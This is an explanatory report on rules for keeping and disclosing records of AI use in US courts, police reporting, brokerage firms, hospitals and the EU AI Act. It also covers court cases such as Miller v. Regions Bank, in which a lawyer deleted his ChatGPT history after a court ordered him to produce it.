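Parties can also agree to keep logs. In *James v. Cerebras*, a case in Martínez-Olguín's court, the two sides negotiated a protocol for finding and handing over electronic documents, which a magistrate judge approved in July 2026. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol* (2026), it covers logs of how each side revised its prompts when it used AI to search for relevant documents. It also requires checking a random sample of the documents that the software set aside as irrelevant, and no more than 3% of that sample may turn out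 to be relevant. Each side had a reason to insist on a log because a bad prompt by the other side could hide evidence it needed. The protocol does not cover the drafting of briefs, where seeing the prompts would help the opponent less and disclosing them would be riskier for the lawyer.

### Whether courts need special rules

Maura Grossman, a professor of law and computer science, and her co-authors, including the retired federal judge Paul Grimm, quote the 2023 orders to argue against them. They point out that under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies that its legal arguments and factual claims have support. A lawyer who cites an invented case has broken that rule, whether or not a chatbot invented it.

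They also argue that the orders do harm. Some orders don't make clear which tools they cover, such as whether a lawyer must disclose that she corrected her prose with Grammarly. Explaining how she used AI can also reveal her strategy. Different judges demand different statements, and Grimm told Law360 that lawyers who appear before many of them are likely to make mistakes. Cautious lawyers may avoid AI altogether, and people who cannot afford a lawyer may lose a tool that helps them. The three authors would prefer rules for a whole court, adopted after public comment.

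Grossman made more specific objections to the Californian orders. Martínez-Olguín requires the lead trial lawyer to verify AI-generated content personally, but in large cases other people usually check the citations. If the lead lawyer signs without repeating their work, the certificate names someone who didn't do the checking. Grossman expected lawyers to respond to the requirement to save every prompt by saying, "Infringes on work product, don't use it."

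Two decisions in 2024 favoured this side. In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit had proposed requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked all the text it produced. Many lawyers commented that they were already responsible for accuracy, and the court dropped the proposal in June 2024, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026). Magistrate Judge Fuentes withdrew his order after almost a year. He had found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to a summary in Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

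Judges who kept their orders see them partly as warnings. Kang told Law360 that lawyers caught with fake citations kept saying they had not known AI could invent cases, and he wanted to educate them. Judge Gene Pratter of Pennsylvania compared her order to an older one requiring people who represent themselves to disclose help from a lawyer who does not appear in the case. Yeary adds that if a brief looks suspicious, the other side can test its certificate and use it as a starting point for a motion to penalise the lawyer. Esquire Solutions expects disclosure rules to make law firms discuss AI use that their staff now keep to themselves.

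Courts can punish false citations without a special rule, as Grossman and her co-authors argue. But Rule 11 does not require lawyers to tell a judge anything about their use of AI, so the judge has to ask. The Fifth Circuit needed two rounds of questions to get Hersh to admit using it. The rule that the court had proposed and then dropped would have required her to address AI use when she filed the brief. She might have lied, but the judges would then have had a signed denial to test from the start. They would still not have known which tool she used, because the proposed certificate did not require her to name it.

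Grossman told Law360 in early 2024 that problems with fake citations would go away as lawyers learned the limits of AI, but two years later the database cited in *Fletcher* listed hundreds of cases from American lawyers. Her 2023 prediction with Grimm and Brown, that most search engines and word processors would soon include generative AI, has held up better. If almost every brief passes through such software, almost every honest lawyer will certify that they used AI, and judges will learn little from the certificates. Orders that require lawyers to disclose which passages AI drafted, and how someone checked them, will stay useful for longer.

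In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, the plaintiff asked Judge Wang to set aside her standing order requiring the certificates. He argued that it compelled him to speak in violation of the First Amendment, denied him due process and equal protection, and intruded on work product. In April 2026 she rejected these arguments as "without merit." The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* agrees, noting that courts routinely make lawyers certify word counts, the delivery of documents and the funding of some briefs.

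That comparison is persuasive for a certificate stating whether AI was used. But other courts do not have to follow *Hessert*, because it is one trial judge's ruling on her own order. The work-product objection would also be stronger against an order to hand over prompts, which can reveal how a lawyer thinks about a case.

### Judges' own use of AI

The orders above bind people who file court papers, but not judges. Part 161 applies to documents that a lawyer or party prepares for a court, so it does not cover a judge's opinion. New York has a separate Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence for its court system. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* describes Part 161 and the policy together as an attempt to set a statewide minimum standard. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy permits AI in court proceedings, subject to ethical safeguards and oversight. The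 chief justice of Texas has said that his court will discuss a complete ban.

Like the American orders, the Canadian directions from 2023 cover people who file documents with the court, but not judges. Yukon's applies to "any counsel or party", and Manitoba's to materials filed with the court. If a litigant suspects that AI invented a quotation in the ruling against her, these rules provide no certificate from the judge for her to check.

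### Draft One and the missing drafts

Rules for police reports have gone further towards real record-keeping, after a dispute over Draft One, a product from the body-camera company Axon that writes a first version of an officer's report. The software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera but does not analyse the video. A language model then turns the transcript into a narrative, with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in. The officer edits the text, types her name under a statement that she has reviewed it, and copies it into the department's records system.

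In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported, based on public records and Axon's manuals, that the original draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. This was deliberate, as an Axon product manager had explained at a public discussion, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors.

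EFF objected that nobody could then tell which parts of a report came from the officer. If a report describes a suspect making a threatening gesture, the officer may have seen it, or the model may have inferred it from the audio. If the officer's testimony later contradicts the report, she can blame the software, and nobody can easily prove her wrong. Supervisors also could not find out how often officers corrected the drafts, or whether the model kept making the same mistakes.

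Axon told Ars Technica, for *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that Draft One followed the existing practice of police departments, which save only the final report. Another Axon employee had compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save each version as she types. EFF convincingly answers that a Draft One report combines text from a company's software with text from an officer, whereas a word-processor draft has one author.

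Axon's software kept a limited activity log, which recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. EFF found no built-in way for a department to list all its AI-assisted reports, and the police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not produce such a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports from about four months, because each carried a disclosure statement that staff could find by searching for "draft one". A disclosure statement can help an investigator assemble a sample of reports, even though it does not show who wrote which sentence.

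Without waiting for better records, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept narratives produced with AI.

### California's law on police drafts

Utah was the first state to regulate police reports written with generative AI. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 180* requires a disclaimer on any report written wholly or partly this way, and requires the author to certify that they have read it and reviewed it for accuracy. The court orders take the same approach.

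California went beyond a statement. Its law, SB 524, took effect on 1 January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces the text. When an officer uses AI to write an official report, the police department must:

- name every AI program on the report and state that AI wrote all or part of it;
- have the officer sign to verify that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true;
- keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report;
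- keep an audit trail, for just as long, that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio footage went into the report.

The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the law. Its members represent people accused on the basis of such reports. As in *Cerebras*, the side that demanded records would otherwise have had to trust its opponent. Grossman's objection to saving prompts is also weaker here, since a police report is meant to record what an officer saw and heard, not a lawyer's strategy.

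An earlier version of the bill would have required departments to keep every draft. The final law requires them to keep only the first, which it defines as the text "produced solely by artificial intelligence." A defence lawyer can compare that draft with the signed report and see what changed, but not when or in how many steps. The law also requires a department to identify the footage, but not to keep it for as long as it keeps the report, so an audit trail could point to a recording that no longer exists.

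When the governor signed the law, EFF wrote that departments using Draft One as it was then built could not comply unless officers saved the drafts themselves. Axon changed the product, and its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes an option, announced for December 2025, that stores the original draft before the officer edits it. The option is off by default. A second setting deletes stored drafts along with the footage they are based on, and Axon warns departments in the guide not to use it if they keep reports longer than footage.

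Other settings are meant to make officers read what they sign. A department can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and block the report until the officer removes them. The department can also require her to change between 10% and 40% of the words, although moving words around counts as a change. These checks make it harder to sign a draft unread, but they do not produce a review record, because the log entries listed in the guide do not include how much the officer changed or how long she spent reviewing the draft. The checks can also fail. Axon told one police department that a bug had let officers bypass some of the safeguards on at least three occasions.

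The stored draft is also limited as evidence because Axon does not store the extra details that the officer can dictate or type before the software writes it. The guide encourages officers to add these details because they improve the draft, but the log shows only whether the officer supplied any. If the threatening gesture appears in the original draft but not in the audio, the model may have invented it, or the officer may have supplied it.

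## Record-keeping rules in medicine and finance

Brokerage firms and hospitals had detailed record-keeping duties long before they used AI. A broker must be able to show years later what it told a customer and when it placed an order, and a hospital must be able to trace who opened a patient's file. Regulators designed these rules for trades, letters and patient data, so most of these duties cover an AI system's output only if it ends up in one of those.

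### What a brokerage firm must keep

Two rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, set out the basic record-keeping duties of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker-dealer must create, including a daily record of purchases and sales, and a ticket for each customer order with its terms, the account, the price and the time the firm received it. Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must keep these records and requires it to keep others, such as business communications. The firm must keep the daily trading record for six years, and order tickets and communications for three.

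Suppose in 2026 a broker asks an AI tool to summarise a document about a corporate bond. The bond repays investors in 2039, but the broker tells a retired customer by email that it will repay her in 2029, and she buys it. When she finds out two years later, the rules still require the firm to have the email, the order ticket and the daily trading record. None of these shows whether the AI tool got the date wrong or the broker misread a correct summary. A saved copy of the summary would show which happened, but it is unclear whether the firm has to keep one.

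Rule 17a-4 also governs how firms store electronic records. Until the SEC amended it in October 2022, they had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. They may now choose ordinary storage with a complete, time-stamped audit trail, which must capture:

- every change to a record, and every deletion of all or part of it;
- the date and time of each action that created, changed or deleted it;
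- the identity of the person responsible, if there was one;
- whatever else someone would need to confirm that the record is authentic and to re-create the original.

The last item requires more than a hash chain, which cannot restore the old text. If the broker changed 2029 to 2039 in his email, the firm would have to be able to produce the original version.

However, the audit trail would not cover the AI summary. It applies only to records the firm already has to keep. When the SEC adopted the option, it explained that this means final records, and not drafts unless another rule covers them. A firm can therefore have a complete history of an email from the moment it was sent but no record of the AI output it was based on.

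### FINRA's advice on prompt logs

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises broker-dealers under the SEC's oversight. In its annual oversight report for 2026, FINRA (2025) gave generative AI its own section for the first time. The most common use it found among firms was summarising documents and extracting information from them, as in the bond example.

FINRA advised firms to monitor prompts and outputs, which it said "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting." It also suggested tracking which model version was used and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors. A firm that did all this would have most of what it needed to investigate the bond email.

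The word "may" matters because this is guidance. FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements and that readers should not infer a duty to adopt the practices it describes. In its review, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the law firm Debevoise found FINRA's report significantly more specific about monitoring than the previous year's edition.

FINRA published its 2027 report in December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. For AI agents, FINRA suggested detailed activity logs, narrow access to the firm's systems and clear authority to shut an agent down. Logs only help to explain damage after an agent has caused it. FINRA also suggested keeping agents out of trading and payment systems altogether,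 which would limit the damage they could do.

Neither regulator had adopted AI-specific retention rules by the summer of 2026, according to a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers covered in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The panellists said existing rules generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. Red Oak, a technology company, assembled the panel, but FINRA takes the same position and describes its rules as technologically neutral.

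### Whether a prompt is a business communication

Someone still has to decide what an old rule covers before applying it to a new tool. Rule 17a-4(b)(4) requires a broker-dealer to keep the communications it sends and receives, including internal memoranda, "relating to its business as such." Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* notes that this phrase has been in the rule since 1961 and that the SEC has never defined it.

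The rules are fairly clear for chatbots that communicate with customers. *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025) explains that chatbot messages may count as correspondence or as retail or institutional communications, depending on who receives them, and that each type has its own review and retention duties. The dispute is about the prompts that employees type for their own work and the answers they get.

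Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* gives a hypothetical example in which a compliance officer uses his personal ChatGPT account to draft a procedure for reviewing employees' own securities trades. The firm adopts the procedure, which turns out to lack key elements. When FINRA asks who wrote it, he admits to using ChatGPT but has kept neither the prompts nor the responses. FINRA then accuses the firm of failing to keep records and failing to supervise him.

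The firm could answer that he had not communicated with anyone, because a prompt is a command to a machine, like a database search or a spreadsheet formula, and nobody expects a firm to keep those as communications. It could add that drafting a compliance procedure is not part of its "business as such", which is trading securities. It could also argue that, since the rule specifically mentions internal memoranda, those might be the only one-sided communications it covers.

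The argument about commands is the strongest of these. The wording argument treats "including" as introducing a complete list, although lawyers usually read the word as introducing examples. The "business as such" argument is weakened by a February 2026 ruling that Diamond and Sheridan describe. The firm Arete Wealth Management argued that it did not have to keep certain text messages about compliance and outside sales, partly because the phrase was too vague to enforce, and a federal court in Illinois rejected this.

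On the other side, Diamond and Sheridan suggest that a prompt is an indirect communication with the AI company's employees, who maintain the system and sometimes review what users type. That argument is too broad, because it would make a letter typed into an online word processor a message to the software company. It also fails if the firm runs the model on its own computers. Their comparison with FINRA's treatment of customer chatbots is better, since it shows that a communication does not need a human author. But a customer reads the chatbot's messages, while nobody outside the firm reads the compliance officer's messages.

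The rule's purpose is a more persuasive reason to keep the exchange. The officer's prompts would show how much care he took, what he misunderstood and whether he checked the result. If firms can discard the prompts, staff can hide shortcuts from an examiner. That is a good reason for the SEC to require prompt logs, but it does not establish that a rule about communications already requires them.

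The SEC wrote in 2001 that a message's content and audience determine whether a firm must keep it. This test doesn't settle whether the firm had to keep the officer's prompts, because their content was plainly about the firm's work but their only audience was a piece of software. If he had pasted ChatGPT's answer into an email to a colleague, the firm would probably have had to keep the email, because it would have had a human audience. But the email would not show what he had changed in the answer before sending it.

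The SEC may soon narrow the rule. It has put a "deregulatory" change on its agenda, after years of penalties against firms whose staff discussed business in unrecorded text messages. It scheduled a proposal for October 2026 that would clarify or remove the phrase, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026).

The industry's main trade association, SIFMA, wants the SEC to go further. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* requests a clearer definition of the communications that firms must keep, and safe harbours for firms that try to comply. According to a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, SIFMA contends that the rules were originally meant for formal, written messages to clients about matters of substance. If the SEC accepted that view, firms would still have to keep the customer's email about the bond, but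 almost certainly not an employee's prompts.

Diamond and Sheridan think the current SEC is unlikely to seek large penalties from firms that do not keep prompts. They still advise cautious firms to restrict staff to approved AI tools that save prompts and outputs. This is sensible because a later administration may enforce the rule differently, and a firm cannot recover prompts it has deleted. The saved records would also help the firm investigate its own mistakes.

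### What HIPAA logs record

The security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires American hospitals to have audit controls, mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in computer systems containing patient data. The same requirement applies to outside companies that handle patient data for a hospital, including most vendors of AI note-taking tools.

The HIPAA rule is meant to protect patient data. Hospitals use the logs to catch, for example, an employee who looks up a neighbour's test results, so a typical entry shows which user opened or changed which file, and when. The rule does not specify what else an entry must contain or how long hospitals must keep the logs. HIPAA's six-year retention period applies to security policies and other documents the rule requires, but lawyers disagree about whether it also covers raw logs.

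In the apixaban case, an access log might show that the AI tool read the patient's notes at 14:02 and that the junior doctor saved the discharge summary at 14:11. The log could help rule out tampering by a third person. But it would not have to show whether the tool's draft listed apixaban, because a vendor could comply with HIPAA by logging that its tool produced a draft, without keeping the text.

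### Transparency rules for decision-support software

Other federal rules cover the design of the software. Since January 2025, the federal health technology office has required developers of certified health-record systems to give users information about any predictive decision-support tools the developers supply. Such a tool might estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, or recommend a treatment based on patterns in past cases. The information includes the tool's intended use, its training data, its known limits and how the developer tested it.

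Ezell et al. call this system documentation. An investigator could learn from it that a developer had trained a sepsis tool mostly on data from adults, but not what score the tool gave a particular child on a particular night.

The same regulation comes closer to requiring a review record for older, rule-based alerts, such as drug interaction warnings. The software must let users give feedback on these alerts and be able to export that feedback with the alert, the action taken, the user, the date and the place. The requirement does not cover predictive tools, although these records would be more useful to an investigator there because the reasons for the tools' advice are harder to see.

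In December 2025 the health technology office proposed removing the duty to supply information about predictive tools, as part of a wider cut to its certification requirements. If something went wrong, the change would make it harder for a hospital to find out how the tool was built. It would not affect records of the tool's individual outputs, because the regulation never required them.

### Telling patients about AI

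California and Texas have laws that require health providers to tell patients when they use AI. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

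AB 3030 also exempts any message that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed. The exemption makes sense for patients, who mainly need to know when no professional has checked what they are reading. For an investigator, it has the same drawback as Florida's court certificates. A message without a notice could have been written by a doctor, written by AI and reviewed by a doctor, or written by AI and sent unreviewed without the notice the law requires. AB 3030 does not require the clinic to keep evidence of the review.

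Two Texas laws require health care providers to disclose their use of AI. Since September 2025, SB 1188 has required health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review every record the AI creates, following the state medical board's standards. HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care by the day the care begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

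A disclosure at the start of treatment resembles Judge Starr's certificate, which lawyers filed before writing their briefs. A patient can learn from the disclosure that AI may be used in her care, but not which sentence in her discharge summary came from a model. The duty to review AI-created records is more useful, although a signature may be the only evidence that the review took place.

### The dispute over clean notes

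The law rarely determines what happens to AI drafts, so hospitals have to decide for themselves. An AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note can also leave behind a transcript, prompts, confidence scores and suggestions the doctor rejected. Some health lawyers want most of this kept out of the patient's chart.

Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah of the law firm Epstein Becker Green, who advise health systems, would decide whether to keep AI material based on the role it played. Flynn would include an AI output in the medical record if it materially informed or documented a clinical decision. He accepts that prompts and confidence scores may be useful for audits, but warns that keeping too much creates risks in litigation and that "excess AI artifacts muddy" the narrative of the clinical note.

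Shah says that content a clinician has reviewed belongs in the chart, drafts and advice fall under the hospital's retention policy, and system logs and confidence scores go into technical files. He recommends a separate "AI system record" to show that the hospital managed the risk responsibly.

A clean chart has a medical purpose as well as a legal one. The next doctor has to read it quickly and act on it. If an unsigned draft listed a drug the patient never took, a tired doctor could mistake the entry for a prescription.

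An investigator needs the draft to be kept somewhere, though not necessarily in the chart. Under Shah's scheme, the draft discharge summary in the apixaban case would fall under the retention policy. If the hospital deleted drafts after 30 days and the family complained two months after the stroke, the investigator would have only the signed summary and perhaps some technical logs, and could not tell whether the model left out apixaban or the junior doctor deleted it.

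A separate record would satisfy both sides if the hospital linked each draft to the signed note and kept it as long as the note. Flynn's worry about litigation would remain, because a patient's lawyer can demand a file wherever the hospital stores it. The two lawyers' clients are also the likely defendants. A patient who believes a hospital ignored a correct AI warning would want the rejected suggestions kept.

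Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, discusses English law, under which a patient must prove both that a doctor was negligent and that the negligence caused the harm. Such claims often fail for lack of evidence, because the hospital knows far more than the patient about what happened. Berz therefore argues that "[o]pacity should not improve the defendant's forensic position" and that courts may draw an adverse inference when a party fails to preserve or disclose information about an AI system within its control.

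Her argument gives hospitals a legal reason to keep drafts, which they can weigh against Flynn's reason to limit them, but it is weaker than an explicit duty to keep them. A hospital that deleted every draft after 30 days under a routine policy, before anyone had complained, could say it had nothing to hide. A court might accept that, but hospitals cannot know in advance whether it would. Even if a court inferred that the hospital did have something to hide, the hospital's safety team would still not know what to fix.

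### Logging under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record "events" automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, those that prioritise emergency patients and many that form part of medical devices. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor how the system works in use.

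For most systems, the Act does not list the events that must be logged. A developer could reasonably argue that tracing a failure requires a log of inputs, outputs and model versions, but Article 12 does not require the full text of each output. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Identifying these people provides a basic record of review, but it does not show how carefully they checked the match.

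Article 19 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, such as the hospital or bank that uses the system. Other laws can require longer retention, and both articles let financial institutions keep the logs with the documents they already maintain under financial law. A later section covers the Act's separate duty to report serious incidents.

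Six months is short compared with the three years for which a broker's emails must be kept. A patient may take more than six months to learn that an AI system played a part in her care, and a rejected borrower may take that long to find a lawyer. The logging duty would probably not cover the tools in the bond and apixaban examples, because summarising a document or drafting a routine note does not in itself make a system high-risk.

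These duties do not apply yet. Under the original Act, they would have started on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and many older summaries still give that date. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

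### Who must keep what

The table lists these duties, with California's law on police reports for comparison. The retention period for investment advisers, who are covered by a separate SEC rule, comes from InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. SIFMA wants to shorten it to three years, the period for broker-dealers.

| Who | What they must keep | For how long | Does the duty name AI outputs? |
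|---|---|---|---|
| US broker-dealers | Daily record of trades | Six years | No |
| US broker-dealers | Customer order tickets | Three years | No |
| US broker-dealers | Communications about their "business as such" | Three years | No. Chatbot messages to customers can count, but the status of internal prompts is unsettled |
| US investment advisers | Communications that their own SEC rule covers | Five years | No |
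| US hospitals and vendors that handle patient data | Records of activity in systems containing patient data | No specific period for the logs | No |
| Health providers in California and Texas | Nothing under the AI disclosure laws, which require notice to patients | Not applicable | California's law covers AI-written messages, but only requires a notice |
| Providers and deployers of high-risk AI in the EU | Automatic logs under their control | At least six months, once the duties apply | No, only "events" for most systems |
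| California police departments | First AI draft of a report, and an audit trail | As long as the report | Yes |

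## Court cases that turned on AI records

Few rules require lawyers to keep their prompts or an AI tool's answers, but a judge who suspects a false filing can order a lawyer to hand over whatever records exist. In *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026), Judge Harold Mooty of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama gave such an order, and the lawyer deleted his account instead.

### A deleted ChatGPT account

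H. Gregory Harp, who practises alone, represented Jackie Miller in an employment case against Regions Bank. On 30 November 2025 he filed a brief opposing the bank's request for judgment without a trial. The cases Harp cited were real, but Judge Mooty found four quotations in the brief that did not appear in those cases or in anything else he searched. Mooty ordered Harp to explain how he had produced the brief.

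Harp replied in writing that he had researched the law on vLex, a legal database, written the brief himself and used Microsoft's Copilot to check the grammar. He said he did not know where the false quotations came from and that he had not used AI to generate them, and he did not mention ChatGPT.

At a hearing on 20 April 2026, he said he had used ChatGPT "to do a general search" but that AI had not written any of the brief. When Mooty pressed him about the quotations, he first said that to his knowledge they had not come from ChatGPT, then that they could have, and finally that he knew they had not because he had checked them. He had not looked at his ChatGPT history, but offered to "try to pull a log."

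Mooty accepted the offer that day and ordered Harp to submit screenshots of every ChatGPT conversation about the case. Nine days later, Harp handed in a flash drive with an unsigned note, which stated that his account "has been deleted" and that he had tried in good faith to recover it. He did not say who had deleted it. Mooty ordered him to explain that under oath and to submit every message he had received from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

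The emails showed that Harp had deleted the account on 23 April, three days after the order to produce its contents. At 6:21 that morning, OpenAI confirmed that his paid subscription would not renew but would stay available until 30 April, one day after the court's deadline. Four minutes later, it confirmed that he had requested a refund for the unused days. The refund was $5.27 and, on Mooty's reading, ended Harp's access immediately.

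Harp then admitted deleting the account and said that after the hearing he had been "extremely upset that I had used ChatGPT at all." Mooty found that Harp had acted in bad faith and drew the adverse inference that the missing history would have shown that ChatGPT generated the four quotations. He publicly reprimanded Harp, removed him from the case, suspended him from practising in the district for six months and referred him to the state bar. Harp also had to send the order to his clients, opposing lawyers and the judge in every case he was handling.

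Mooty would have stopped at the reprimand if the quotations had been the only problem. Two months earlier, he had declined to fine or suspend another lawyer who had filed false citations, admitted using AI and apologised. He wanted the penalty for a cover-up to be clearly worse than the penalty for the original mistake, so that lawyers would have a reason to be candid.

### What the other records supplied

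OpenAI's emails also showed that Harp bought his subscription on 26 November 2025, four days before he filed the brief, although he had told Mooty that he used the free version. Mooty inferred that Harp had bought it for this case, which is plausible but not certain. The hearing transcript recorded Harp's changing answers, and anyone could check the quotations against the published cases.

None of these records contains a prompt or an answer. Nobody knows what Harp asked ChatGPT for, whether ChatGPT presented the false passages as quotations, or whether Harp looked any of them up. The adverse inference settled the question for disciplinary purposes but established none of these facts. Mooty noted that the penalties he imposed for the false quotations would stand even if Harp had never used AI, so he could hold Harp responsible without the log.

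The inference of bad faith also depended on when Harp deleted the account. A judge would have little reason to infer bad faith if a lawyer routinely erased his chats before anyone questioned a brief, or if a hospital deleted its AI drafts on a schedule.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case with the invented precedents, the chat history survived. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and Judge Kevin Castel ordered the other side to produce copies. Steven Schwartz, who had researched the brief, and his colleague Peter LoDuca filed texts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz later told the court that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but his prompts showed that he had begun by asking it to argue his side and then asked it for supporting cases. Castel found that ChatGPT had been Schwartz's only source for the substance of the argument.

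The history also showed that Schwartz had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had said yes. That points to a specific remedy, teaching lawyers that a chatbot cannot verify its own citations. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty for what he called "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court" (quoted in Vaquill AI, 2026).

Technical records can also clear a lawyer of using AI. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, a federal case in Missouri, an insurer's lawyers blamed wrong case names, dates and courts on typing errors and impaired vision. The judge did not believe them. According to French lawyer Damien Charlotin's database of such cases, the court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person, not an AI tool, had made the errors. The court still imposed costs and a fine and ordered one of the lawyers to withdraw.

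### Two judges' withdrawn orders

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew their own orders. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case contained false quotations and misstated outcomes, which a lawyer for the company pointed out in a letter. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes. His order misquoted the law and named people who were not parties to the case, and the state's lawyers asked him to clarify it.

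Neither judge publicly mentioned AI until Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them that October. Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission and against his chambers' policy. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

Harp had to answer under oath and hand over his emails. The parties before Neals and Wingate had no comparable way to demand records from a judge, and they had no certificate to test because the certification rules do not bind judges. Wingate had earlier attributed his mistakes to clerical error and removed the faulty order from the public docket. The two judges' eventual explanations may well be accurate, but neither judge published a chat history, so the public has only their letters as evidence.

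An appeal can sometimes correct such an order without any explanation from the judge who wrote it. Charlotin's database includes a November 2025 decision in which Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order because the judge had relied on two false quotations.

### Who may see the logs

Mooty wanted to read Harp's chats privately, as part of his own inquiry into a false filing. It is harder for one side in an ordinary lawsuit to obtain the other side's chats, because the work-product rule may protect them. The results so far look inconsistent:

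| Case | Who used the AI tool | For what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Heppner*, federal court in New York, February 2026 | A criminal defendant, without direction from his lawyers | Preparing his defence | No protection |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court in Michigan, February 2026 | A plaintiff representing herself | Preparing her case | Protected |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado, March 2026 | A plaintiff representing himself | Preparing his case | Protected, but he had to name any tool he had used on confidential material |
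| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, June 2026 | A principal of a company that had lawyers | Preparing the company's case | Chats protected, but not the documents shared with ChatGPT |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court, June 2026 | A defendant representing himself | Preparing his case | Protected |
| *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, federal court in Connecticut, November 2026 | An expert witness's research assistant | Choosing the documents she would read | Prompts must be disclosed |

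Bradley Heppner, charged with fraud, used the chatbot Claude to create 31 documents about his case. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover the documents because an AI platform is not a lawyer, and because its privacy policy allowed the company to share users' data with third parties, including the government. He also ruled that they were not work product because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to create them.

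The plaintiffs in *Warner* and *Morgan* represented themselves, so they had no lawyer who could have asked them to use AI. Someone who represents herself does a lawyer's work, and her notes reveal her strategy just as a lawyer's would. In *Assini*, the other side subpoenaed the AI provider, instead of the defendant, for his prompts, uploads and outputs, but the court cancelled the subpoena. Spencer Fane reports that the defendant compared his chats to notes on a legal pad, and that the court agreed, following *Morgan*.

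These cases can be reconciled with *Heppner* more easily than *Tate Group* can. In *Tate Group*, as in *Heppner*, a person who had lawyers typed the prompts himself, but Judge Grant Dorfman protected the chats. He attributed the difference to the Texas rule, which covers material prepared "by or for a party." The federal rule for civil cases also mentions documents that a party prepares, so Rakoff's reliance on the absence of a lawyer's instructions is open to challenge. For now, a client who wants to use a chatbot to prepare for a lawsuit is safer if his lawyer has told him to.

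Lawyers' own prompts are better protected, although they can lose that protection. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes an order in a copyright case where lawyers had written prompts to test an AI system. The order kept prompts that no witness had used private, but the lawyers had to produce those they had given to investigators or to the client's witnesses, because those people testified about the tests. The other side could then find out how many attempts it had taken to get the result the witnesses described.

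Chats unrelated to preparing for a lawsuit do not qualify as work product. *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* (Felz and Seremetis, 2026) reports that a Delaware court used ChatGPT records in a dispute over a $250 million payment. The court found that the chief executive of a gaming company had followed the chatbot's guidance in breaching the agreement under which his company had bought another for $500 million. The records mattered as evidence of what the executive intended, not because the chatbot had made an error.

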